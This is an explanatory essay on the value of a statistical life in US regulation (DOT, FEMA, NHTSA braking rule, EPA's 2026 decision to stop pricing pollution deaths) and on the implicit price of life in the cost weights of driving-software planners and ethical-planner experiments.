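American safety agencies value averted deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which avoids the disability objection because it contains no health weights. Averting a death normally counts the same whether the person is 8 or 80, disabled or not. The US Department of Transportation currently uses a VSL of $14.2 million. For somebody with 35 QALYs still to live, that is about $400,000 per QALY, several times the top of NICE's standard range. The figure is higher partly because NICE has to consider what else a fixed health budget could buy, while a VSL measures what people would spend of their own money.

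### How economists estimate it

Most American estimates come from wages. Employers generally have to pay more to fill a dangerous job than a safe one, so economists collect data on workers' pay and on death rates in their jobs, then fit an equation of roughly this form:

annual pay = a + b × (yearly risk of death at work) + adjustments for education, experience, region and so on

The coefficient b is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose workers who face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year earn $1,300 more per year than similar workers who do not. Then b is $1,300 / 0.0001, or $13 million. Among 10,000 of these workers, an average of one more dies each year, and together they earn an extra $13 million.

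This works only if workers know the risks and can turn the job down. A roofer who underestimates the danger will ask for too little extra pay, and one with no other offers may get none. Dangerous jobs also tend to be noisy, dirty or exhausting. If $500 of the $1,300 makes up for that, the VSL is really $8 million. Economists try to adjust for such differences, but they rarely have data on all of them. The people who take risky jobs may also mind risk less than everyone else, in which case their wages understate what other people would pay for safety.

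The other method is to ask people how much they would pay to reduce a risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the VSL is $13 million. A survey can include retired people and can ask about deaths from cancer or air pollution, which wage data do not cover. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and most people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Someone who offers $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk might offer only $200 to remove one ten times as large. The second answer implies a VSL of only $2 million, so the estimate can depend more on the size of the risk in the question than on the person's beliefs about safety.

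A 2025 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared 277 VSL studies from 49 countries, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. But the VSL depends on income no matter how many studies there are. Poorer people have less to spend on safety, so their survey answers and wages produce a lower VSL. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on interim values for the World Health Organization, therefore advises analysts to show separately who gains from a policy and who pays for it.

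### The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million

The department based its figure on wage studies. In 2013 two of its senior officials, Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, set the VSL at $9.1 million in 2012 prices. Because the studies disagreed, they also told analysts to test their results at $5.2 million and $12.9 million. The department has updated the central figure since then with a formula:

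new VSL = old VSL × (growth in prices) × (growth in real incomes)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, which the department set at 1, so a 10% rise in real incomes raises the VSL by 10%. The formula gives $14.2 million for 2025, according to the table that the U.S. Department of Transportation keeps up to date in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The 56% increase since 2012 reflects inflation and higher pay, not new evidence about how people value risk. If the test values had grown at the same rate, they would now be about $8 million and $20 million.

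The formula can also change the VSL for reasons unrelated to safety. Between 2019 and 2020 the VSL rose by 6%, from $10.9 million to $11.6 million, although inflation was low. Many low-paid workers lost their jobs in the pandemic, which raised median earnings among those still working. That probably explains most of the increase.

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a default value of $7.4 million in 2006 prices, which is about $12 million in 2025 prices before any adjustment for income. Agencies have also disagreed about whether the value should depend on age. The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult rate. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission returned to a single value in February 2026, citing legal and fairness problems and the practice of other agencies.

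### A calculator for disaster grants

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses the VSL in its Benefit-Cost Analysis Toolkit software. A town that wants a federal grant for a tornado shelter or a flood wall can enter its evidence into the toolkit. The software adds up the damage, injuries and deaths the project should prevent, converts them into today's money and divides the total by the project's cost. According to Michael Baker International's *De-Mystifying Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a ratio of 1.0 or higher indicates that the project is eligible. FEMA also offers ready-made benefit figures for some common projects, so the town can skip the full calculation.

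The town supplies the facts about its project, but FEMA sets the dollar value of a death. In the 2009 version that value was $5.8 million, according to Adjusters International, a firm that handles disaster claims. FEMA counted $1,088,000 for an injury that required a hospital stay, $90,000 for one that needed treatment but not a hospital stay, and $12,000 for one that people could treat themselves. By 2015 the value of a death had risen to $6.6 million.

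A hypothetical shelter shows how much the value per death and the discount rate matter. It costs $2 million, lasts 30 years and prevents an average of one death every 50 years, or 0.02 deaths a year. At $5.8 million per death, its benefits are worth $116,000 a year. At FEMA's discount rate of 7%, 30 years of those benefits are worth about $1.44 million today. The ratio of benefits to costs is therefore 0.72, and the town gets no funding. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death, the ratio would be 1.76 and the shelter would pass. It would also pass at the old $5.8 million if the discount rate were 3%, because the ratio would be 1.14.

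At a 7% discount rate, a death averted 30 years from now counts for about an eighth of one averted today, so a town disputing its score has reason to check the discount rate as well as the VSL. The town can find both figures, and FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) explains where the standard values come from, but a patient who scored just under Kaiser's 8% cut-off has no comparable document.

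### The automatic braking rule

Regulators also use the VSL to help decide what software carmakers must install. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. The system monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes if the driver fails to, and it must be able to brake for pedestrians.

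GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts NHTSA's estimate of the cost at $354 million a year, or about $23 per vehicle. In return NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. Dividing the whole cost by the deaths alone gives

$354 million / 360 = about $980,000 per death averted

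This estimate is too high because it gives no value to the prevented injuries. If the average injury counts as 1% of a death (an illustrative assumption), preventing the 24,000 injuries is equivalent to preventing another 240 deaths. The cost then falls to $590,000 per death or equivalent prevented.

At $14.2 million each, the 360 averted deaths are worth about $5.1 billion, or 14 times the cost. The rule would pass on averted deaths alone at any VSL above $1 million, so the disagreement over wage studies and surveys doesn't affect the result. A much higher cost per vehicle would affect it. The $354 million is spread over roughly 15 million vehicles, and the averted deaths are worth about $330 per vehicle. If carmakers had to add new sensors at several hundred dollars a car, the value of the averted deaths alone would no longer cover the cost.

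The $23 estimate is presumably so low because most cars already have the equipment. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. The rule requires better performance than many of those systems now deliver, including at high speed and in the dark.

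On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. The reason, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. The agency is also asking for evidence on cars that brake unnecessarily, which can cause crashes. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the proposal. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

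By NHTSA's own figures, the delay could cost more than it saves. If each year's new cars built to the new standard would save 360 lives over their time on the road, a two-year delay could mean 720 more deaths, valued at $10.2 billion, while saving carmakers $708 million. That is an upper limit, because some cars will meet the standard early, and if the technology really isn't ready, the estimate of 360 was too high. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the same department was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

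Which losses an agency counts can matter more than the exact VSL. In a retrospective review of its safety standards, NHTSA found that their benefits in 2019 were 23 times their costs when it included the value of lost quality of life, but 5 times their costs when it counted only economic losses.

### What EPA stopped pricing in 2026

In January 2026 EPA issued a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, which generate electricity for the grid and for data centres, without putting a dollar value on deaths from two pollutants, ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). Nitrogen oxides help to form both in the air, and studies link PM2.5 to early death, especially in people with heart or lung disease. For decades EPA had estimated how many deaths a rule would avert and multiplied that number by its VSL. According to EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review*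 (2026), the agency is "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" and will report only tons of emissions until it is confident in its modelling.

EPA justified the change by saying that the old dollar figures gave the public a false sense of precision. Each figure depended on a chain of uncertain estimates, including how pollution spreads, how many people it kills and what a death is worth. EPA often simplified the calculation by applying one national average benefit to every ton of pollution removed. The agency argues that the uncertainty has grown as the air has become cleaner, because the effects of low concentrations are harder to measure. It also wants to examine whether to count benefits in places that already meet the national air quality standards.

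Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, answers that EPA already had ways to show the uncertainty. The agency's software produces a range as well as a central estimate, and outside scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed its methods. Most of the experts consulted found no safe level of PM2.5, so people can still benefit when air that meets the standard gets cleaner. The organisation also notes that compliance costs are uncertain, yet EPA still states them in dollars.

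EPA's concern about the national average is reasonable, because a ton of nitrogen oxides released upwind of a city probably does far more harm than a ton released in a desert, and one figure per ton hides the difference. But the sensible response to a rough estimate is to report a wide range. A February 2026 letter to EPA, published by the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2026), makes the same point about uncertain health benefits: "what is certain is that they are not zero."

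The effect on the arithmetic is simple. The usual sum is

net benefit = V × deaths averted + other benefits − cost

If all of a rule's benefits come from cleaner air and the analyst doesn't put a dollar value on them, only the rule's cost is left in the total. This has the same effect on the total as setting the value of a statistical life to zero. Any rule that costs money then shows a net loss, however many people it saves, and any repeal that saves money shows a net gain.

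EPA's 2024 standard for PM2.5 shows the size of the change. The agency expected the standard to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032, with up to $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million, or roughly $130,000 per death prevented. Even if the estimate of deaths prevented were ten times too high, the cost would be $1.3 million per death, far below any VSL the agencies use. An analysis that left out the health benefits would show a $600 million loss.

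The turbine rule is much smaller, and it could either improve or harm health. It tightened the limits for some turbines and loosened them for certain large, efficient ones. EPA estimated a net saving of $4.8 million to $12.4 million a year at a 3% discount rate, because the efficient turbines burn less fuel. Its yearly emissions figures add up to anything from a cut of 765 tons of nitrogen oxides by 2032 to an increase of 220 tons, depending on how many of the efficient turbines companies build. The larger financial saving goes with the increase in pollution, so the dollar totals don't show whether the rule would save lives or cause more deaths. EPA also counted 30 years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine but stopped counting emissions and the running costs of the stricter controls in 2032.

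When EPA proposed a broader version of the rule, it did put a dollar value on the health benefits in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024). The benefits were worth between $27 million and $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*.

EPA denies that it is ignoring deaths. In the Washington Examiner's *EPA denies report it is abandoning measurement of deadliest regulated pollutants*, a spokesperson said that not pricing a health effect is different from not considering it. Officials can indeed still weigh deaths by judgement, and EPA did tighten some of the limits, but the value they place on a life is then implicit and outsiders can no longer check it. The change may be temporary. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reports that EPA head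 Lee Zeldin told Congress in May that the agency was working on a more precise method.

### Who has to use the number

Because earlier methods are public, outsiders can run the calculations themselves. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated about $780 billion in harm from the extra air pollution caused by repealing federal standards for cars and power plants. Anyone who thinks that estimate is too high can check its assumptions, including the value of a statistical life, and redo the calculation.

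A company's engineers seldom have to produce such a calculation. The Department of Transportation wrote its VSL guidance for its own analyses, and FEMA does not endorse the use of its values outside its grant programmes. The braking rule sets the tests a carmaker's vehicles must pass, but it does not set a price per death for the many decisions the tests leave out, such as how sure the software should be that a shape on the road is a person before it brakes hard in traffic. For those decisions, the carmaker can use a VSL of $14.2 million, a tenth of that, or no figure at all.

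## What patents and source code show about driving software

The planner in driving software has to trade safety against delay several times a second, whether or not its designers ever discussed the price of a life. Much of this software is secret, but Google described one such trade in a patent, and Baidu and comma.ai have published their code.

### How a planner chooses

*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner from Apollo, the open-source driving project run by the Chinese search company Baidu. The software marks rows of points on the road ahead, covering at least 8 seconds or 200 metres of driving, and joins them with smooth curves. It gives each curve a penalty, which is higher if the car would turn sharply, pass close to an obstacle or stray from the middle of the lane. The chain of curves with the lowest total penalty becomes the path, and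 a similar search sets the speed along it. The planner treats traffic rules as hard limits, so they are not part of the total.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and somebody might step out from behind it. The planner has three options. It gives each option one point per second of delay, then adds the chance of hitting the person multiplied by a collision weight. The table uses invented figures to show each option's total under three collision weights.

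| Option | Chance of a collision | Delay | Total at weight 1 million | Total at weight 10 million | Total at weight 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 in 1 million | 0 seconds | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Slow down | 1 in 10 million | 2 seconds | 2.1 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Crawl past | 1 in 100 million | 8 seconds | 8.0 | 8.1 | 9.0 |

The car keeps its speed at a weight of 1 million, slows down at 10 million and crawls at 100 million. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, or about 0.56 cents a second, the three weights are equivalent to about $5,600, $56,000 and $560,000 per collision avoided.

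Multiplying both the collision weight and the delay weight by ten would make every total ten times larger and leave the car's choice unchanged. The life-cost parameter is therefore the ratio between the two weights. *What is the Best Way to Optimally Parameterize the MPC Cost Function* (2022), a study of how to tune such formulas, uses this to save work by fixing one weight and adjusting others relative to it.

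### The table in Google's patent

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), Google's US patent 9,176,500, describes a driverless car that has stopped behind a large truck and can't see the traffic light properly. The car could move into the left-hand lane for a better view. To decide whether to move, it multiplies the severity of each bad event by its probability and adds up the resulting penalties.

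| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses other useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
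| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties total 8 points if the car has no right turn planned and 58 if it does. Knowing the colour of the light is worth 100 points. The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from behind the truck and a 90% chance from the other lane, so changing lanes gains 30 points. Without a planned turn, the score is 30 − 8 = 22, which is above the patent's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. With a planned turn, the score is 30 − 58 = −28, so the car stays in its lane.

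Losing the turn for certain costs 50 points, the same as a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. If the detour takes two minutes, the lost turn costs about 67 cents at the same $20 an hour. The implied price is then

$0.67 × 2,000 = about $1,300 per pedestrian struck

If one in ten of those pedestrians died (an invented share), the cost would be about $13,000 per death averted, or roughly a thousandth of the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. To match the department's figure, the patent's severity score for hitting a pedestrian would have to be more than 100 million. Pedestrian collisions are so rare that the patent's score of 100,000 is far too low, even though a missed turn scores only 50.

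With no turn planned, the car would also change lanes for a view of the traffic light, even if the chance of hitting a pedestrian rose almost thirteenfold, to about 1 in 7,700. This comparison is less clear-cut, because a car that can see the light is also less likely to run it. The patent assigns the 100 points for helping the car decide when to accelerate on green, which sounds more like convenience than safety, but it allows such values to include a reduction in risk.

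There is no evidence that Google or Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google's project, ever used these numbers in a car. They are in the patent "for illustrative purposes" and do not appear in its claims, the part with legal force. They also conflict with figures elsewhere in the patent, which put the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 0.1% in the lane nearest the kerb and 0.07% in the lane nearest the middle of the road, 70 to 100 times the probability in the table. At 0.07%, the pedestrian penalty alone would be 70 points, more than twice what the better view is worth. The inventors evidently chose round numbers to show how the calculation works.

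*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022), a later patent owned by Waymo, describes the same weighing of information against risk. Waymo presumably thought the method worth protecting, but a patent only lets a company stop others from using an invention and does not require the company to use it.

### Choosing what to hit

A Baidu patent covers the rarer case in which the car can no longer avoid a crash. Zhu, Kong and Jiang (2020), in *Post collision analysis-based vehicle action optimization for autonomous driving vehicles*, propose that the car should work out a collision cost for each object around it and steer towards the cheapest. One version of the formula is

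total cost = object cost × location cost × (speed cost + direction cost)

The object cost comes from a table that the company fills in beforehand. A pedestrian has a higher object cost than a vehicle, whose frame protects the people inside, or a static obstacle such as a light pole. The patent's text gives this ranking but no values. The speed and direction costs rise with the difference in speed and heading, and the company can fit both cost curves to driving statistics.

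The location cost protects the people in the driverless car. In one version it equals e^(1/x) − 1, where x is the distance from the point of impact to the driver or passenger. Suppose the car can hit either a light pole, with the impact 1 metre from its passenger, or a pedestrian, with the impact 2 metres from its passenger. If x is in metres, the location cost is 1.72 for the pole and 0.65 for the pedestrian. With equal speed and direction costs, and without an optional term for people in other vehicles, the car hits the pole only if the pedestrian's value in the table is more than about 2.6 times the pole's.

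Engineers can use statistics to determine how much worse a fast crash is than a slow one, but somebody at the company still has to decide how much a pedestrian counts. The patent shows that Baidu's engineers had thought about such a table, which companies tend not to publicize. As with Google's table, the patent does not show that any car uses the method.

### Apollo's default weights

Published code is better evidence than a patent because people can actually run it. Apollo has four planning algorithms, according to Baidu's *开发者说丨Planning 模块源代码分析*, an article for developers. One of them, the lattice planner, takes its weights from a settings file called planning_gflags.cc. A programmer's blog post, *Lattice Planner规划算法权重*, reproduces these defaults from the file:

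| What the weight applies to | Default |
|---|---|
| Progress along the road | 10 |
| Risk of collision along the road | 5 |
| Jerk, meaning sudden changes in acceleration | 1 |
| Sideways comfort | 10 |
| Distance from the ideal line | 2 |

Baidu gives progress a weight of 10 and collisions a weight of 5, but we can learn very little about its priorities by comparing them, because each weight multiplies a quantity with its own units. Suppose the progress term measures how far the car falls below its target speed in metres per second. If an engineer switched to kilometres per hour, every shortfall would become 3.6 times larger, and the weight would have to drop from 10 to about 2.8 to keep the totals the same. The collision weight would then be the larger of the two, although the car would drive exactly as before.

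The lattice planner also has a separate check for collisions. It first generates many candidate paths. *Apollo Lattice Planner学习记录*, another programmer's notes on the code, lists 12 possible end points for the sideways movements alone: the centre line and half a metre to either side of it, at each of four distances up to 80 metres. The planner ranks the paths by total cost, then checks them in order, starting with the lowest cost, and discards any that would hit something. The collision weight therefore mostly affects which path the car takes among those that pass this check.

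Apollo's other planners build the collision check into the cost. The planner that Fan and colleagues describe assigns no cost to an obstacle beyond a certain distance, then a rising cost as the car gets closer. Inside a safety buffer, the cost jumps to a very large value that marks the path as unusable. The speed-planning code in *Planning-Apollo速度决策规划*, also a programmer's blog post, sets the cost of a collision to infinity.

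Apollo's infinite cost applies only to collisions that the software predicts, so it does not amount to an infinite price on life. If a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1-in-10,000 chance of stepping out, the software will probably predict that the pedestrian stays put, and the path past them will pass the collision check. That pedestrian's safety then depends on how wide the buffer is, how heavily the planner penalizes passing close, and how fast the car is going. More caution on any of these would make the passenger's trip slower or less comfortable, so these three quantities are where to look for Apollo's life-cost parameter. Fan and colleagues call the distance at which the penalty begins "negotiable based on the scenario".

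Baidu's road tests were too short to show whether Baidu chose well. By May 2018 this planner had driven about 68,000 kilometres. American roads have roughly one death per 130 million kilometres driven, so a planner several times as dangerous as a human driver would almost certainly have completed the tests without killing anyone.

### Following distance in openpilot

openpilot, made by the American company comma.ai, is driver-assistance software that people add to their own cars with a separate device. It can steer and control the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) gives the weights that its speed planner used at the time: 5 for time to collision, 0.1 for the gap to the car in front, 10 for acceleration and 20 for jerk. A smooth ride has the biggest numbers, but the warning about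 units applies here too.

The gap to the car in front is easier to interpret, because its meaning doesn't depend on the rest of the formula. Suppose one setting keeps the car 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and another keeps it 2 seconds behind. At 30 metres per second, about 67 miles an hour, those gaps are 45 and 60 metres. The longer gap delays the passenger by half a second, which is worth 0.28 cents at $20 an hour. If it lowered the chance of a death by one in a billion per trip, it would cost about $2.8 million per death averted, well below the department's $14.2 million.

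Other drivers move into a long gap, which is annoying and makes the car brake. That is a better reason to follow closely than saving time. Shane, a volunteer with a 2017 Toyota Corolla, published a modified copy of openpilot with three following profiles. The one for traffic stays closer to the car in front to discourage drivers from cutting in. The software also lengthens the gap when the car ahead slows down and shortens it when that car speeds up. Open code lets outsiders inspect the trade between safety and convenience and also change it, which can affect everyone else on the road.

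comma.ai has moved the parameter itself. In late 2021 it shortened openpilot's following distance at almost all speeds, and it compared the new distances with the median among human drivers in its users' data. It also made the car brake later when approaching a stopped vehicle, because the old behaviour felt unnatural. The yardstick was how people drive, and people often follow too closely.

Drivers can adjust the parameter too. comma.ai's *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* passes the driver's chosen "personality" to the function that sets the planner's weights. Drivers can't adjust other numbers, such as the caps on acceleration in ordinary cruise mode, which are 1.6 metres per second squared from a standstill and 0.6 at 40 metres per second. The software also has a collision warning, which goes off once the planner has counted more than two predicted crashes.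 Safety then depends partly on how quickly the driver reacts.

### When the planner learns from drivers

In 2022 comma.ai added an experimental mode in which openpilot drives at the speed its model predicts a human would choose, including for bends, traffic lights and stop signs. According to the company's announcement, *openpilot 0.9.0*, the cruise speed the driver sets becomes only an upper limit, while the rule for following distance still applies. An auditor could therefore still read the following-distance rule, but could not look up how much the car slows near a school.

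A planner of this kind is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it on recordings of people driving, adjusting the values until its output resembles what the drivers did. None of the values is a weight on collisions or delay, so the trade between them comes from the drivers in the recordings. If they pass parked vans at 30 miles an hour, the network will probably do the same. The training target and the choice of recordings therefore serve as the life-cost parameter, and an engineer who removes the most aggressive drivers from the data raises the implied price of life.

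Some developers instead train a planner by trial and error in a simulator. They have to specify a reward with penalties for crashing and for being slow, so the ratio between the two can again be read directly. That ratio describes what the developers asked for, but the finished network may behave differently, especially in situations that were rare in training.

Testers have to audit a learned planner by watching what it does. Suppose they run it through thousands of simulated streets where somebody might step out, varying how likely this is. They find that the car will slow down, losing two seconds worth 1.1 cents, to remove a 1-in-100-million chance of a death, but not a 1-in-a-billion chance. Its implied price is then between $1.1 million and $11 million per death averted. The testers would need to repeat this for cyclists, rain, night driving and other conditions, because a network may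 not apply the same price everywhere. The results would also depend on whether the simulator gets the risks right.

Evidence is mixed on whether learned planners are safer, a benefit that might justify giving up readable weights. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) compared sixteen textbook planners with the one in UniAD, a research system that learns to drive from camera images. In a test on recorded city drives, one textbook planner had a collision rate of 0.14%, against 0.53% for UniAD's. However, the learned Diffusion Planner, with an extra refinement step, came first on a benchmark of difficult simulated traffic. No textbook planner was best on every test, and UniAD dates from 2023, so the comparison provides little evidence about the best learned systems on the road today.

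### Who picks the numbers

Inside a company, the engineers who tune the planner usually set the weights. They run it in simulation and on the road, look at what went wrong, change a weight and try again. *What is the Best Way to Optimally Parameterize the MPC Cost Function* describes how researchers automated this process. They reduced the eleven weights in their formula to five adjustable ones to save computing time. They then searched for settings that made the car follow its intended path and speed closely while keeping the ride comfortable, and tested separately whether a setting made the system crash. They chose these goals from practical experience, and the process did not require anyone to put a value on a death.

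Most implicit parameters probably get into driving software as side effects of fixing other problems. If passengers complain about sudden braking, an engineer can raise the weight on comfort. The car will then brake less readily for a shape that might be a person, which lowers the implied price of a life. Uber made a comparable choice when it built a delay before hard braking into its test car.

Companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a particular weight. The comment beside Apollo's collision weight of 5 reads "Weight of longitudinal collision cost", which explains what the number does but not why it is 5. Some academics have built planners with explicit ethical weights, but Baidu and comma.ai wrote their code to make cars drive, and a reader has to infer any value it places on human life from how its parts interact.

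Passengers may soon change the planner's weights by talking to the car. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a language model that takes a request in ordinary words and resets the weights, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Its instructions require it to explain the changes in simple terms without mentioning weights, parameters or cost. If one of those weights affects how much room the car gives cyclists, a passenger who asks the car to hurry could lower the value the software assigns to a cyclist's life, and the explanation would not include the number.

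## Experiments on planners, people and language models

Researchers who write their own planner can change one weight, keep everything else the same and count the simulated injuries, which outsiders can't do with the software in a carmaker's vehicles. Experimenters can't set such a weight directly in people or language models, so they ask them to make choices and infer which weights would produce the answers.

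### Sharing risk in simulated traffic

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that estimates how much risk each candidate path puts on every road user, including the people in the car:

risk = probability of a collision × harm

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance of a serious injury, which the team estimated from American crash records. It depends mostly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The harm model also uses the angle and point of impact, and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles. It ignores age, sex and quality of life.

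Leaving those out is in line with the 2017 rules of the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel appointed by the transport ministry. Under these rules, software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when a crash is unavoidable. The commission also put human life ahead of animals and property. Rules like these restrict what a planner may consider, but they don't specify how many seconds of delay a given cut in risk is worth.

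Geisslinger and colleagues combine the risks in a weighted sum, based on four principles:

- Total risk, measured as the average across all road users.
- Equality, the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- Worst case, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. The designer can shrink this term by raising it to a power.
- Responsibility, a discount on the risk to people who create the danger themselves, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

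The planner adds this sum to its penalties for delay and discomfort, as an ordinary planner would. It also has a cap on risk. If every path exceeds the cap, the planner ignores delay and comfort until it finds an acceptable path again.

The principles can conflict. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, with the following invented risks per million passes.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Average plus difference |
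|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A planner that considers only total risk picks path A. One that gives equality the same weight as total risk picks B, which lowers the cyclist's risk a little and raises the passenger's by more. It also ranks C above A, although C is five times as dangerous for the passenger and no safer for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it seems a serious problem for an equality term with a large weight. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of the planner have also argued that its principles can directly oppose each other.

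The responsibility discount makes the implied price of a life vary from person to person. If a pedestrian who runs into the road gets a discount of 50%, the total-risk term counts the danger to that pedestrian at half the usual rate, so the car will give up only about half as much time to reduce it. The team intended the discount to discourage people from deliberately stepping out in the knowledge that the car will stop. But the paper acknowledges that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running away from an attacker.

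Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. Judged by the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical and selfish planners were both safer for everybody than the standard one. The ethical planner put much less risk on other road users than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to its own car was similar or slightly higher.

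The results from simulated crashes were less clear. Total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, which the team attributed to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The team left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did. It gave the principles equal weights as an example and left the real choice to a "social consensus". The experiment supports the claim that a planner can move risk away from cyclists, but it doesn't show how the principles should be weighted.

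### What sharing the risk costs in distance

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner leaves open how efficiently the car travels, which matters for judging how much efficiency it gives up for safety. They measured this in their own experiment, which used 683 scenarios, mostly at a T-junction and the rest on a highway or where two lanes merge. The egoistic version of their planner minimised the risk from the car's point of view, the altruistic version minimised it from the other road users' point of view, and the collective version minimised the average of the two.

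Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. The ranges in the table come from three settings for how well other road users could predict what the car would do.

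| Traffic | Egoistic: average distance travelled | Collective | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging lanes | 92.6 | 91.6 to 94.2 | 91.0 to 99.7 |
| T-junction | 52.3 | 51.7 to 52.0 | 46.4 to 51.2 |
| Highway | 109.0 | 108.2 to 109.5 | 101.4 to 110.0 |

The collective version never travelled more than about 1.2% less distance than the egoistic one, and in some settings it travelled further. When others could easily predict its movements, it drove more assertively and merged into narrower gaps.

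Even a 1% delay isn't obviously cheap, though. The American average is one death per 130 million kilometres. If half of that risk falls on people in the car and half on everyone else, cutting the others' risk by 15% and raising the occupants' by 8% would avert about 5 deaths per billion 20-kilometre trips. If each trip takes half an hour, a 1% delay is 18 seconds, or 10 cents at $20 an hour. That comes to about $19 million per death averted, somewhat more than the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. This calculation is very rough because it applies results from a few seconds of simulated driving to a whole trip, but it shows that a large percentage cut in a tiny risk can still cost a lot per life saved.

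The study's measure of risk also depends on what each driver knows. A collision between two cars is equally likely for both of them, though the harm may differ. Tolksdorf and colleagues let the probability differ too, because one driver may know less than the other about what is going to happen. In their example, a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The manoeuvre may be safe, but the other driver could not have known that. Some of the reduction in risk of up to 22.3% may therefore come from fewer unpleasant surprises, not fewer injuries. Surprised drivers do sometimes swerve, but the simulation didn't capture this because the other vehicles couldn't react. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain each driver was.

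In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) show that small changes to the weights in such a formula can suddenly switch a car to a different path. Their simulated car is stuck behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. They score four possible paths by how well each suits a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes being followed. With equal weights, the path that passes closest to the cyclist scores best and staying behind scores worst.

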